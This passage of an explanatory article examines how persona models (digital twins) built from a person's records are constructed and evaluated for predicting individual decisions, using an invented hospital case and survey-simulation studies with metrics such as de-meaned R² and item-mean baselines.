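# Testing whether a persona model chooses as its human would in new, high-stakes decisions

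## What is a persona model, and what does it mean for it to act as its human would?

A persona model is a language model set up to answer or act as one particular real person would. Its maker starts with a base model, a general-purpose language model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has trained on text by millions of people, and adds information about one person, such as letters, messages, interview transcripts, survey answers and records of past choices. Many researchers call the result a digital twin. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) call it a personal agent and distinguish it from a personalised assistant. A personal agent replicates its user, while a personalised assistant is a tool fitted to its user. An assistant that books aisle seats because its user likes them need not resemble the user.

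In an invented case, Ruth, a 74-year-old retired schoolteacher, lies unconscious in hospital. An operation would probably give her several more years, but it has about a one in ten chance of killing her and a larger chance of leaving her unable to live alone. She left no instructions, but she did leave forty years of letters, a decade of email and six hours of recorded interviews with a granddaughter who was writing a family history. She never discusses an operation like this one in any of it. Her family has built a persona model from this material and now asks it whether Ruth would accept the operation.

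In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. They suggest training a language model on such a patient's own emails, posts and health records, then asking it what the patient would want.

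Research firms already sell panels of digital twins that answer surveys in place of people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) notes that one start-up in the field, Simile, raised $100 million. It also lists agents that would negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes agents that would trade their owners' surplus solar power in a simulated local market. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in advance care planning, some participants imagined an agent defending their wishes against their relatives, though some wanted a human to approve the most serious decisions.

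### Three ways of building one

The simplest method is to put information about the person in the model's prompt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated voice interviewer talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. They then put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in the instructions of a base model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version) and told it to imitate the speaker. The prompt can also use survey answers. Peng and colleagues gave each persona model its human's answers to more than 500 questions.

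This method doesn't change the base model. The prompt preserves only what the person said, in their own words and with the surrounding context. If Ruth's granddaughter never asked about hospitals, the base model will fill the gap with whatever seems likely for a woman like Ruth. A journalist who sat for one of these interviews describes this gap-filling in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*. His agent's output included a correct guess that he grew up with dogs and a made-up story about him falling onto a table of snacks at a college party. Someone who didn't know him could not have told which was true.

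Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on the person's own texts, storing the information in the model's weights. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) did this with people's private message histories. Each training example was a stretch of conversation, and the target was the reply the person had actually sent. This training rewards matching the person's wording, and most of the wording in most messages is habit, such as length, slang, punctuation and the way someone declines an invitation. The model therefore learns habits well, but a conviction that Ruth voiced in two letters out of three thousand may hardly change the weights, even if it would settle the question of surgery. As a partial remedy, Earp and colleagues propose training on medically relevant documents more often than on, say, a shopping history.

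Retrieval keeps the archive outside the model. When a question arrives, a search program picks the passages closest to it in meaning and places them in the prompt. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that retrieval is used because a large personal record does not fit whole into a prompt. Retrieval preserves particular facts and opinions, sometimes word for word, if the search finds them. But Ruth's archive has no passage about her operation. The search will return the closest passages it has, perhaps a letter about her sister's hip replacement and an angry email about a care home, and the base model has to infer a yes or a no from them.

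*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning, retrieval and combinations of the two, using ten years of one volunteer's messages and a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked the replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped mainly in small talk, retrieval helped mainly with opinions and preferences, and the combinations did best overall. In one example, the persona's stated taste changed with the method even though the message archive was the same. When asked about favourite films and shows, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version named action and fantasy, and a combined version named science fiction such as *Interstellar*.

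### Four meanings of "as she would"

A prediction that Ruth "would accept" can mean at least four things, and they can disagree.

Acting as its human would can mean giving the answer she would have given on a questionnaire. For example, if a researcher had asked her last year about an operation with these odds, the model would try to predict the option she would have chosen. Much of the published work uses this meaning because survey answers are cheap to collect and easy to compare.

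It can also mean what she would do on the day, awake and frightened, with the consent form in front of her. A model can get better at predicting people's answers without getting better at predicting their actions. Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys improved their simulations of survey answers but not of choices in economic games with real money at stake.

It is hard to define what a person would do when she cannot act. Medical law has a standard called substituted judgment for relatives and others who decide for a patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the surrogate must reconstruct what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances if she had been able to decide. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, report an objection from critics who take the wording literally.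 A stroke patient who was competent would presumably not have had the stroke, and so would need no treatment. Whoever asks the question must therefore specify the imagined circumstances, such as whether Ruth is in pain, whether the surgeon has explained the odds well, and whether her daughter is in the room. These details can change what she would do, and a model can only predict the act for the details it receives.

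Phillips and Wendler prefer a different target, the option that best promotes the life the patient valued. This comes close to asking what the patient would endorse after reflection. They imagine a patient who always avoided needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. The patient would decline if competent. In their view, whether the surrogate should also decline depends on whether the patient valued a life free of needles or avoided them for some other reason. Similarly, they argue that if a patient habitually misjudged probabilities and would have misunderstood the risks, that is no reason for the surrogate to base the decision on the same misunderstanding. If Ruth has dreaded hospitals since her husband died in one, it may be accurate to predict that she would refuse, even though she would endorse accepting if she considered the choice calmly.

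The model could also aim for the choice that serves her best, whatever she would say or do. This is called the best interests standard in law, and on the orthodox view surrogates fall back on it when they know too little about the patient's values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks more generally whether an AI agent should do what its user intends or what is good for the user.

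*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how far apart these targets can be. It uses a distinction from political theory between a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, and a trustee, who votes for what the trustee judges to be best. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two smaller models a hundred invented voter profiles. In the delegate condition, the models predicted each voter's vote. In the trustee condition, they estimated which vote would benefit that voter more over time. Support for raising immigration averaged 59% in the delegate condition and 92% in the trustee condition with the most weight on long-term interests. The higher figure was closer to the models' default position, which they gave with no voter in the prompt. Because the voters were fictional, nobody can check either figure for accuracy. The shift is still a reason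 for caution, because asking what is best for Ruth may produce what the base model would recommend to anyone.

These four targets are a rough classification. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, points out that each of the usual standards for deciding on another's behalf is a family of slightly different principles. But the four targets are enough to explain why two people can disagree about whether the same output was right. From here on, we focus mainly on answers and acts, because both can leave a record that a researcher can use to score a prediction. Even with a good forecast of what Ruth would do, her family would still have to decide whether they ought to follow it.

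### Why a likeness of voice proves little

A model can reproduce Ruth's voice almost perfectly with almost no evidence of what she would choose, because the archive holds thousands of examples of her writing but none of a choice she made in a situation like this. If the reply has her dry humour, short sentences and habit of answering a question with a story, the granddaughter will still be inclined to trust the yes or no that comes with it.

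Tests of impersonation do not close that gap, because they measure whether a listener is fooled. Shi and colleagues had people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model of that person. A fine-tuned model with only eight billion parameters and a retrieval memory passed as the person in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best prompted model and 71% for the real people. Wellyanto and colleagues had friends discuss topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The friends picked the real man over his model in 13 of 20 rounds, which is within the range of chance for so few rounds. Neither experiment had the model predict a decision. The result also depends on who is judging. In the study by Guo and colleagues, strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer often preferred a machine's reply to the real one, while friends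 picked out the real replies more often than any machine's.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether making AI twins talk more like their owners also makes them better at predicting their owners' judgments of other people. The team built twins of 710 people from recorded video calls between strangers. They had the twins of each pair hold a simulated first conversation, and used it to predict how much the two real people had liked each other after their own first call. With plain twins, the prediction correlated with the real ratings at 0.28. The team then made the twins talk more like their owners by fine-tuning on recorded speech and by adding a person-specific adjustment to the model's internal activity. This brought no improvement in the test they had planned in advance, and the correlation fell to 0.09 in a second, exploratory round.

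Part of that fall occurred because the fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in roughly 70% of the calls, so the experiment cannot show that a faithful voice harms prediction. Still, fine-tuning for voice did not improve the twins' judgment, which was already poor. The plain twins identified which of two partners liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

A persona model can also reflect its human's thinking without sounding like them. The journalist in Scientific American complained that his agent did not speak like him, but it advised his past self to embrace uncertainty, which echoed what he had written in his journal the day before.

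### Why the decision itself is hard to test

The obvious alternative is to compare the model's predictions with real decisions, but most people face only a few choices like Ruth's in a lifetime, too few to distinguish a good model from a lucky one. Suppose one model predicts yes-or-no decisions correctly 80% of the time and another guesses at random. A single correct prediction favours the better model by odds of only 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Eight correct predictions out of ten raise the odds to about 7 to 1, but Ruth will not face ten operations of this kind. Researchers can instead test the method on one decision from each of many people, but this measures its average accuracy, which may not apply to Ruth.

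No one can rerun the decision, either. People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice, even in a survey, so a single mismatch could mean that the model was wrong or that Ruth would have chosen differently a week later.

Sometimes there is no answer to check a persona model's prediction against. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend persona models for incapacitated patients in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, and they acknowledge this problem. There may be no record of what the patient thought. Nobody can ask her now, and if treatment stops and she dies, nobody ever can. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before it. If Ruth wakes up and says she is glad they operated, her answer also comes after an operation that worked. They propose instead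 giving detailed hypothetical scenarios to people who can still decide, and comparing how well relatives and models predict the answers. Where possible, they would include patients who are about to lose capacity. The design is sensible, but it measures how people answer a questionnaire, and we would still have to infer what they would do when facing the actual decision.

Even a healthy person may be a poor judge of her own model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that learned from people's past choices with agents the same people had instructed in words. For about three-quarters of participants, past choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as instructions did. Participants who let the instructed agent decide for them believed, on average, that it matched them better than the other agent, but it matched them worse.

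## How is agreement between model and person measured?

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, filled in a questionnaire last year, and her persona model has now filled in the same one without seeing her answers. A researcher can score the match in several ways, and the same predictions can do well on one score and badly on another, mainly because people resemble one another. A model that gave every retired teacher the average answer would often be close to Ruth's answers, even though it contained nothing specific to her.

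### Scoring answers one at a time

Exact agreement is the share of questions on which the model picks the option the person picked:

*exact agreement = matching answers ÷ all answers*

Counting exact matches works for yes-or-no questions and for unordered options, such as religions. On a graded scale, it gives no credit for near misses, so a model that predicts "agree" when the person chose "strongly agree" scores the same as one that predicts "strongly disagree". The match rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how lopsided the answers are. If nine in ten people would accept an operation, a model that always predicts acceptance is right for 90% of them but misses every refusal.

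Park and colleagues compared their simulations with two baselines on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing matched 35% of participants' answers, and predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone matched 59.3%. The best prompted simulation, which used both interviews and surveys, matched 72.8%, 13.5 points more than predicting the most common answer.

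Exact agreement also doesn't measure the model's confidence, but the Brier score does. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the squared difference between the predicted probability of yes and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If Ruth refuses, a model that predicted a 90% chance of her accepting scores 0.81, and one that predicted 60% scores 0.36.

For graded scales, Peng and colleagues use a score that gives credit for near misses:

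*accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)*

The mean absolute error is the average distance between predictions and answers. Dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score for agreement. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

Poor predictions can score well on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly along a scale, a random guess is off by a third of the scale on average, which gives an accuracy of about 0.67. Always choosing the midpoint gives 0.75. In the 19-study comparison by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629, GPT-4.1 with no information about the participant scored 0.734, and GPT-4.1 with the participant's full record scored 0.748. The full record added only 0.014, so the 0.748 alone is weak evidence that the persona models had learned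 much about their humans.

A model can have higher accuracy than another that better captures how people differ. Suppose three people answer 60, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Model A predicts 70 for all of them. Its errors are 10, 0 and 10, which average 6.7, so its accuracy is 93.3%, even though its predictions don't distinguish between the three people. Model B predicts 75, 85 and 95. Its predictions have the same order and spacing as the answers, but each is 15 points too high, so its accuracy is only 85%.

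Peng and colleagues found a milder version of this. On a question about feeling a lack of control, adding the full record to a demographic description raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907, but it raised the correlation between predictions and answers from 0.105 to 0.555.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

Normalised accuracy makes allowance for people who do not repeat their own answers:

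*normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest consistency*

Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again after two weeks, and 79.5% of the answers matched. Their best simulation therefore has a normalised accuracy of 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 0.92. Predicting the most common answer for everyone already gives 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or 0.75, so a score of 0.92 does not mean the simulation is 92% of the way to a perfect copy.

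Normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. If Ruth would say yes to a certain question nine times in ten, depending on her mood, two of her answers would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted yes would be right 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). Test-retest consistency is a useful benchmark for exact agreement, but a model that predicts someone's usual answer can beat it.

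### Correlation across people, and across questions

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For predictions *x* and answers *y*, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, the formula is:

*r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]*

A researcher can apply this to one question and many people, or to one person and many questions. The results mean very different things.

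The correlation across people within one question is high only if the model predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers. Model B scores 1, the maximum. The correlation is undefined for model A because its predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Their full persona models averaged 0.197. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.080 even without personal information, because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

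The correlation across questions within one person is much easier to score well on. Here are four invented statements, with agreement on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Statement | Average answer | Ruth's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would want strong pain relief if I were dying | 95 | 90 | −5 |
| I usually follow my doctor's advice | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| I would move in with a relative if I could no longer live alone | 30 | 50 | +20 |
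| I would want a machine to keep me alive with no hope of recovery | 10 | 20 | +10 |

A model that predicted the average answer to each question would correlate with Ruth's answers at 0.97, because nearly everyone wants pain relief and hardly anyone wants the machine. But its predictions would reflect nothing that distinguishes Ruth. Those differences are in the last column, and one of them, her willingness to live with family, might matter a great deal to the surgeon's question.

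Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found the same thing in real answers. For 1,567 participants from the 19-study comparison, they predicted each person's answers from the average of everyone else's. These averages correlated with a participant's answers at 0.415 on average, compared with 0.350 for the persona models, which had the participant's full record.

The same predictions can be judged differently depending on which of the two correlations is used. In the economic games that Park and colleagues ran, their interview-based simulations correlated with participants' choices at 0.48 across the five games within one person, but at 0.11 across people within one game. When the participants were retested, their choices correlated with their original ones at 0.90 and 0.44, respectively.

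Both correlations also ignore whether predictions are too high or too low overall, and a decision can depend on that. If everyone who scores above 72 on the scale would accept an operation, model B predicts three acceptances when only one person would accept.

Researchers can correct a correlation for unreliable answers with a formula named after the psychologist Charles Spearman:

*corrected r = r ÷ √(person's reliability × model's reliability)*

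Reliability here means the correlation between people's answers in two rounds. On survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues report a correlation across people of 0.64 between their best simulation and participants' answers, and 0.76 between participants' answers and their retest. Correcting for reliability raises 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the model tracks people's settled opinions, but its correlation with what they say on a given day is still 0.64.

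### Taking the average answer away

Ahn and colleagues built their main analysis on the last column of Ruth's table. They split each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. Ruth's 50 on living with a relative is an item mean of 30 plus a deviation of 20. They then subtracted the human item mean from answers and predictions alike, pooled every pair of person and question, and squared the correlation:

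*de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²*

Predicting what people in general say does not raise a model's de-meaned R². Squaring makes the values look small, so a de-meaned R² of 4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.2.

They applied it to predictions from four public datasets. They also scored an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer to a question from the average of other participants' answers and uses no information about the person.

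| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19-study comparison | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

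The definition of accuracy differs slightly from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The baseline was more accurate in all four rows. The highest de-meaned R² was in the election survey, and it came mostly from two of the survey's four questions, those on party and ideology. On the patriotism question, the de-meaned R² was 0.05%.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have. Nobody could compute it for a question that no one has been asked, and Ruth's family could use it only if they found patients who had faced a similar choice. It is still a fair check on a claim about individuals, because if a prediction that ignores the person scores 76.9, a model's score of 75.8 is no evidence that the model captures how that person differs from others.

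Normalised accuracy can hide whether a model does better than a simple baseline. In Twin-2K-500, the model's accuracy was 89% of the participants' own consistency, close to the 92% that Park and colleagues reached with Claude Opus 5.5. But the item-mean baseline reached 92.6% in Twin-2K-500, whereas the most common answer reached only 75% in Park's data. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the baseline and the participants' retest consistency the model closes. Park's best simulation closes about two-thirds of it, while the Twin-2K-500 model closes none because it scores below the baseline. Persona models can therefore beat a simple baseline, but even in Park's study, no prompted simulation predicted choices in the economic games more closely than the sample mean did.

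Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human respondents, 52 of them empirical papers that favoured the practice. By the reviewers' criteria, 35 of the 52 checked only averages and 11 also checked how answers were distributed. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none included an item-mean baseline. One of the six was the first version of Park's paper, and the latest version does report how well the most common answer scores as a prediction. Ahn and colleagues chose some of the papers by hand and warn that the pool does not represent the whole field.

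### Stable opinions and noise

A low de-meaned R² might mean that people's deviations from the average were mostly random, in which case no model could predict them. To check this, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart.

Suppose Ruth puts her willingness to live with a relative at 56 in March and 44 in April. The average answer is 30, so her deviations are +26 and +14. Roughly speaking, the average of the two, +20, is stable signal, and the 6 points either side of it are noise. Two answers from one person cannot really separate signal from noise, so the estimate uses thousands of repeated answers from 2,057 people. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in their deviations, and noise the other 38.8%.

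Assuming noise is unrelated to the predictions, the maximum de-meaned R² is 61.2%, which a model would reach if it predicted everyone's stable opinions perfectly. GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum, so most of the variation it missed was predictable.

"Stable" means only that an opinion lasted about a month. If Ruth thought hard about the question during that month and changed her mind for good, this method would count the change as noise. It also can't show whether a view from a 1995 letter still holds.

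The stable signal can be split further into a person's general tendency across questions and a part specific to each question. Some people, for example, agree with most statements a little more than others do. Ruth's four deviations average +5, and Ahn and colleagues would call the stable part of such an average the person signal. Subtracting that average from her deviation of +20 leaves a question-specific part of +15, which they call the person-by-item signal. Of the 61.2 points of stable signal in Twin-2K-500, 6.4 came from general tendencies and 54.8 were question-specific.

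People's survey answers differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, which is a problem for any method that tries to capture a person in a general portrait. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, short of 100% because an earlier answer contains noise too. In the 19-study comparison, participants answered each question only once, so the researchers had to assume that the 61.2% figure applied there too. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 recovered about 9%.

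A person's earlier answer is an excellent guide where one exists, but Ruth never gave one about this operation. Persona models are most interesting in cases like this, where there is no earlier answer to consult.

### Swapping identities

The models' correct predictions of deviations could still be due to chance or to something other than the persona. An identity swap tests for this. The researcher leaves everyone's real answers in place, reassigns each participant's predictions to someone else, and recomputes the score. The score should fall sharply if the predictions are specific to the person they were made for, and hardly change if they would fit anyone equally well.

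Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the 19-study data, always swapping within the same study. De-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The persona models had therefore captured a little real information about their humans.

However, a random swap is a fairly easy test to pass. It may pair Ruth with a 25-year-old man of opposite politics, and a model given only her age, sex and party would predict his choices less accurately than hers. The collapse therefore shows that predictions depend on the persona, but not that they capture anything about Ruth beyond the groups she belongs to. Swapping her with another retired teacher of similar age and politics would be a harder test.

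There is some evidence that models lean towards the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) estimated the average answer for people with a given profile on 15 survey outcomes. Synthetic answers correlated more strongly with these averages (0.586 for Gemini and 0.549 for GPT-5-mini) than real people's answers did (0.436). The paper points out that a model can follow a profile's average more closely without predicting the matched person more accurately.

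### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

In the 19-study comparison, GPT-4.1 predicted participants' answers better when it had more information about them. De-meaned R² was 0.10% with no personal information, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the participant's full survey record. Demographics such as age, income and party therefore gave about half the improvement that the full record did.

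Changing the model made less difference. With the full record and default randomness settings, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, roughly level with GPT-4.1's 3.05%. GPT-4.1 reached 4.44% only with randomness set to zero.

Peng's 19 studies used models from 2025 and found an average correlation across people of 0.197. Park's results with Claude Opus 5.5 look far better, with a correlation of 0.64, but part of the gap comes from differences in method. The 0.64 is an estimate of how opinions would correlate if people could answer on a continuous scale, and such estimates are usually higher than ordinary correlations. The tasks also differed, because Park's simulations used a person's answers to other questions from the same survey, often on related subjects, while Peng's had to predict answers in entirely new studies. These differences make it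 hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the newer model.

Language models tend to give answers that vary too little from person to person. Fine-tuning increased this variation without making the predictions more accurate about individuals. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variation mostly did not match the actual differences between participants. The question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, the signal recovered by GPT-4.1-mini fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points after fine-tuning.

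In SocSci210, one version of the fine-tuned Qwen model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the studies it had trained on, but only 0.73% on studies it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, scored 1.77% on the unseen studies. In Park's study, fine-tuning raised an open model's exact agreement from 69.0% to 75.2%, but that model had trained on other participants' answers to the test questions.

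### Missing information or unused information?

Recovery may be low because the survey records lack the information needed to predict a person's answer to a new question, or because the language model fails to use that information.

The results differ sharply by subject. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about participants' own support for various policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered question-specific signal worth 13.4 points of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. People's answers were about equally distinctive in both sets, with 55.7 and 49.7 points of stable question-specific signal, respectively. The participants' records list party and ideology, which are clearly relevant to policy questions. This suggests that the records lacked relevant information for the other questions. But the model may instead be better at reasoning from party to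 policy than at drawing subtler connections, and Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also fitted a ridge regression to the same survey records. This simple statistical formula gives each entry in a record a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. In the 19-study comparison, its de-meaned R² was 9.00%, compared with 4.44% for GPT-4.1. In Twin-2K-500, it was 15.35%, compared with 5.28% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers caution that the comparison was unequal. The regression was trained on other participants' answers to each target question, so it could learn which parts of a record mattered for that question, while the language model had to work this out from general knowledge.

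Even so, the regression shows that the records held more usable information than the language models extracted. It also left about three-quarters of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500 unexplained, which may be missing from the records or present in a form that a simple formula cannot find. This matters to Ruth's family because a better model might still find the relevant evidence if the archive contains it, but otherwise only another conversation with Ruth could have supplied it.

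## What do studies of simulated survey respondents show?

Many researchers use language models to simulate groups instead of individuals. They describe someone in a few words, such as a 74-year-old retired teacher who lives alone and votes Democrat, and instruct a model to answer a survey as that person would. They repeat this for hundreds of profiles that together match the make-up of a real sample, then compare the simulated totals with the real ones. If such totals were accurate, Ruth's family could learn roughly what share of women like her would accept the operation, but not whether Ruth would.

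Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced these "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many*. The paper reported that GPT-3 reproduced the direction of several differences in political attitudes between groups of Americans, according to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) in *Plausible but Not Valid*. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that their simulated samples matched human averages but misstated how opinions depend on people's characteristics. Those samples, made with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, also varied less than real ones, according to Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) in *LLMs as survey respondents*.

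### Average effects in experiments

Silicon samples have done best at predicting the results of experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' average answers. The difference is called the average treatment effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 US experiments of this kind, with 476 effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as representative samples of Americans would after reading each text, then calculated the effects from its answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

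That could help a hospital choose which of ten leaflets about an operation to test on real patients. It would help less in predicting how many patients a leaflet will persuade, because doubling every effect GPT-4 predicted would leave the correlation unchanged.

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) extended the idea to 276 field experiments from the economics literature and predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly. Their method was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on a second factor. That factor can be a trait of the participants, so a model that is weak on interactions may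 also be weak at predicting how a particular person will respond.

### Noodles and the spread of answers

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated answers vary as real ones do, since two groups can have the same average while their members behave quite differently. It used an unpublished experiment from 2010, which is unlikely to be in the models' training data. Fifty-two Koreans in their twenties imagined a weekly shop under twelve promotions, each offering a coupon, a multi-buy discount, a free gift or a prize draw for one of three brands of instant noodles. They said whether they would buy noodles, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then answered the same questions using the participants' profiles.

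The researchers compared the models with a baseline that ignored the promotion and always predicted the human answers pooled across all twelve. No model beat the baseline on the number of packs. The researchers measured error as the average number of packs by which the predicted answers would have to change to match the distribution of human answers. The baseline was off by 0.64 packs, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 1.47. No model beat the baseline on the purchase rate either, and four models predicted a purchase under every promotion.

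Checking only the averages would have missed much of this. If every simulated shopper bought exactly the average number of packs for each promotion, all twelve averages would be correct, but the spread would be off by 2.67 packs. Nine of the ten models had errors in spread closer to 2.67 than to the baseline's 0.64. Asking the models to reason before answering made the match worse, perhaps because writing out a justification commits a model to one answer.

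The models did much better on brands. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, misjudged each brand's share by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline. The prompts included each participant's stated preferences among the three brands, which probably helped. Moon and colleagues also point out that the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so a baseline that ignored the promotions was unusually hard to beat.

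### An audit of 37 models

A person's answers to different questions are also related. For example, someone who finds work energising usually finds it meaningful too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether simulated answers preserve such patterns, using the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. For 100 of these employees, 37 models filled in the questionnaire from a profile of eleven facts, such as age, education, managerial position and size of employer.

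Most models answered consistently. The researchers had 31 of the models answer the questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 employees. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect repetition, the median was 0.87, and 23 models reached at least 0.78, a published figure for people who take the questionnaire twice. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so this consistency isn't evidence of accuracy.

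The researchers next tested factor structure, which is how questions group into clusters whose answers rise and fall together. The engagement questionnaire, for example, is meant to have clusters for vigour, dedication and absorption. The researchers scored how closely each model's clusters resembled the human ones, with 1 as a perfect match. They then scrambled the question labels to see what score chance would produce.

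| Questionnaire | Average score | Average score by chance | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

For work performance, seven models produced no usable clusters. The engagement score is much weaker evidence than the performance score, even though it looks better, because random labels do nearly as well on engagement.

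The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell simulated questionnaires from real ones. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random simulated questionnaire as more artificial than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median score across the models was 0.99, and the lowest was 0.97. The models avoided the ends of the scale, which was one sign that a questionnaire was simulated. A real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee.

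The classifier failed to distinguish real answers from those generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that produces artificial questionnaires with roughly the same answer frequencies and correlations as a set of real ones, without processing the wording. On a similarity score that combined five properties of the answers, a copula fitted only to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, the best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

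In a follow-up with 47 models, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) rescored everything against the 100 employees alone. A second sample of 100 real employees had an average similarity score of 0.79, and eight models scored higher. The classifier can separate the best models from real people, but the similarity score cannot at this sample size.

The follow-up also gives little reason to expect newer models to solve the problem. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no line's newest release scored higher than an earlier one by that much. GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest of the 47 models. The models ran with little or no reasoning, which may have lowered some of their scores.

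The audit does support one modest use, which is guessing the direction of a link between two measures when planning a study. In 36 of the 37 models, simulated employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged ones performed better, as in the real data. The models were less reliable for estimating the size of such links. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula to each model's simulated answers and used it to predict real employees' performance, 20 of the 37 formulas did worse than guessing the average.

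### Predicting answers from wording alone

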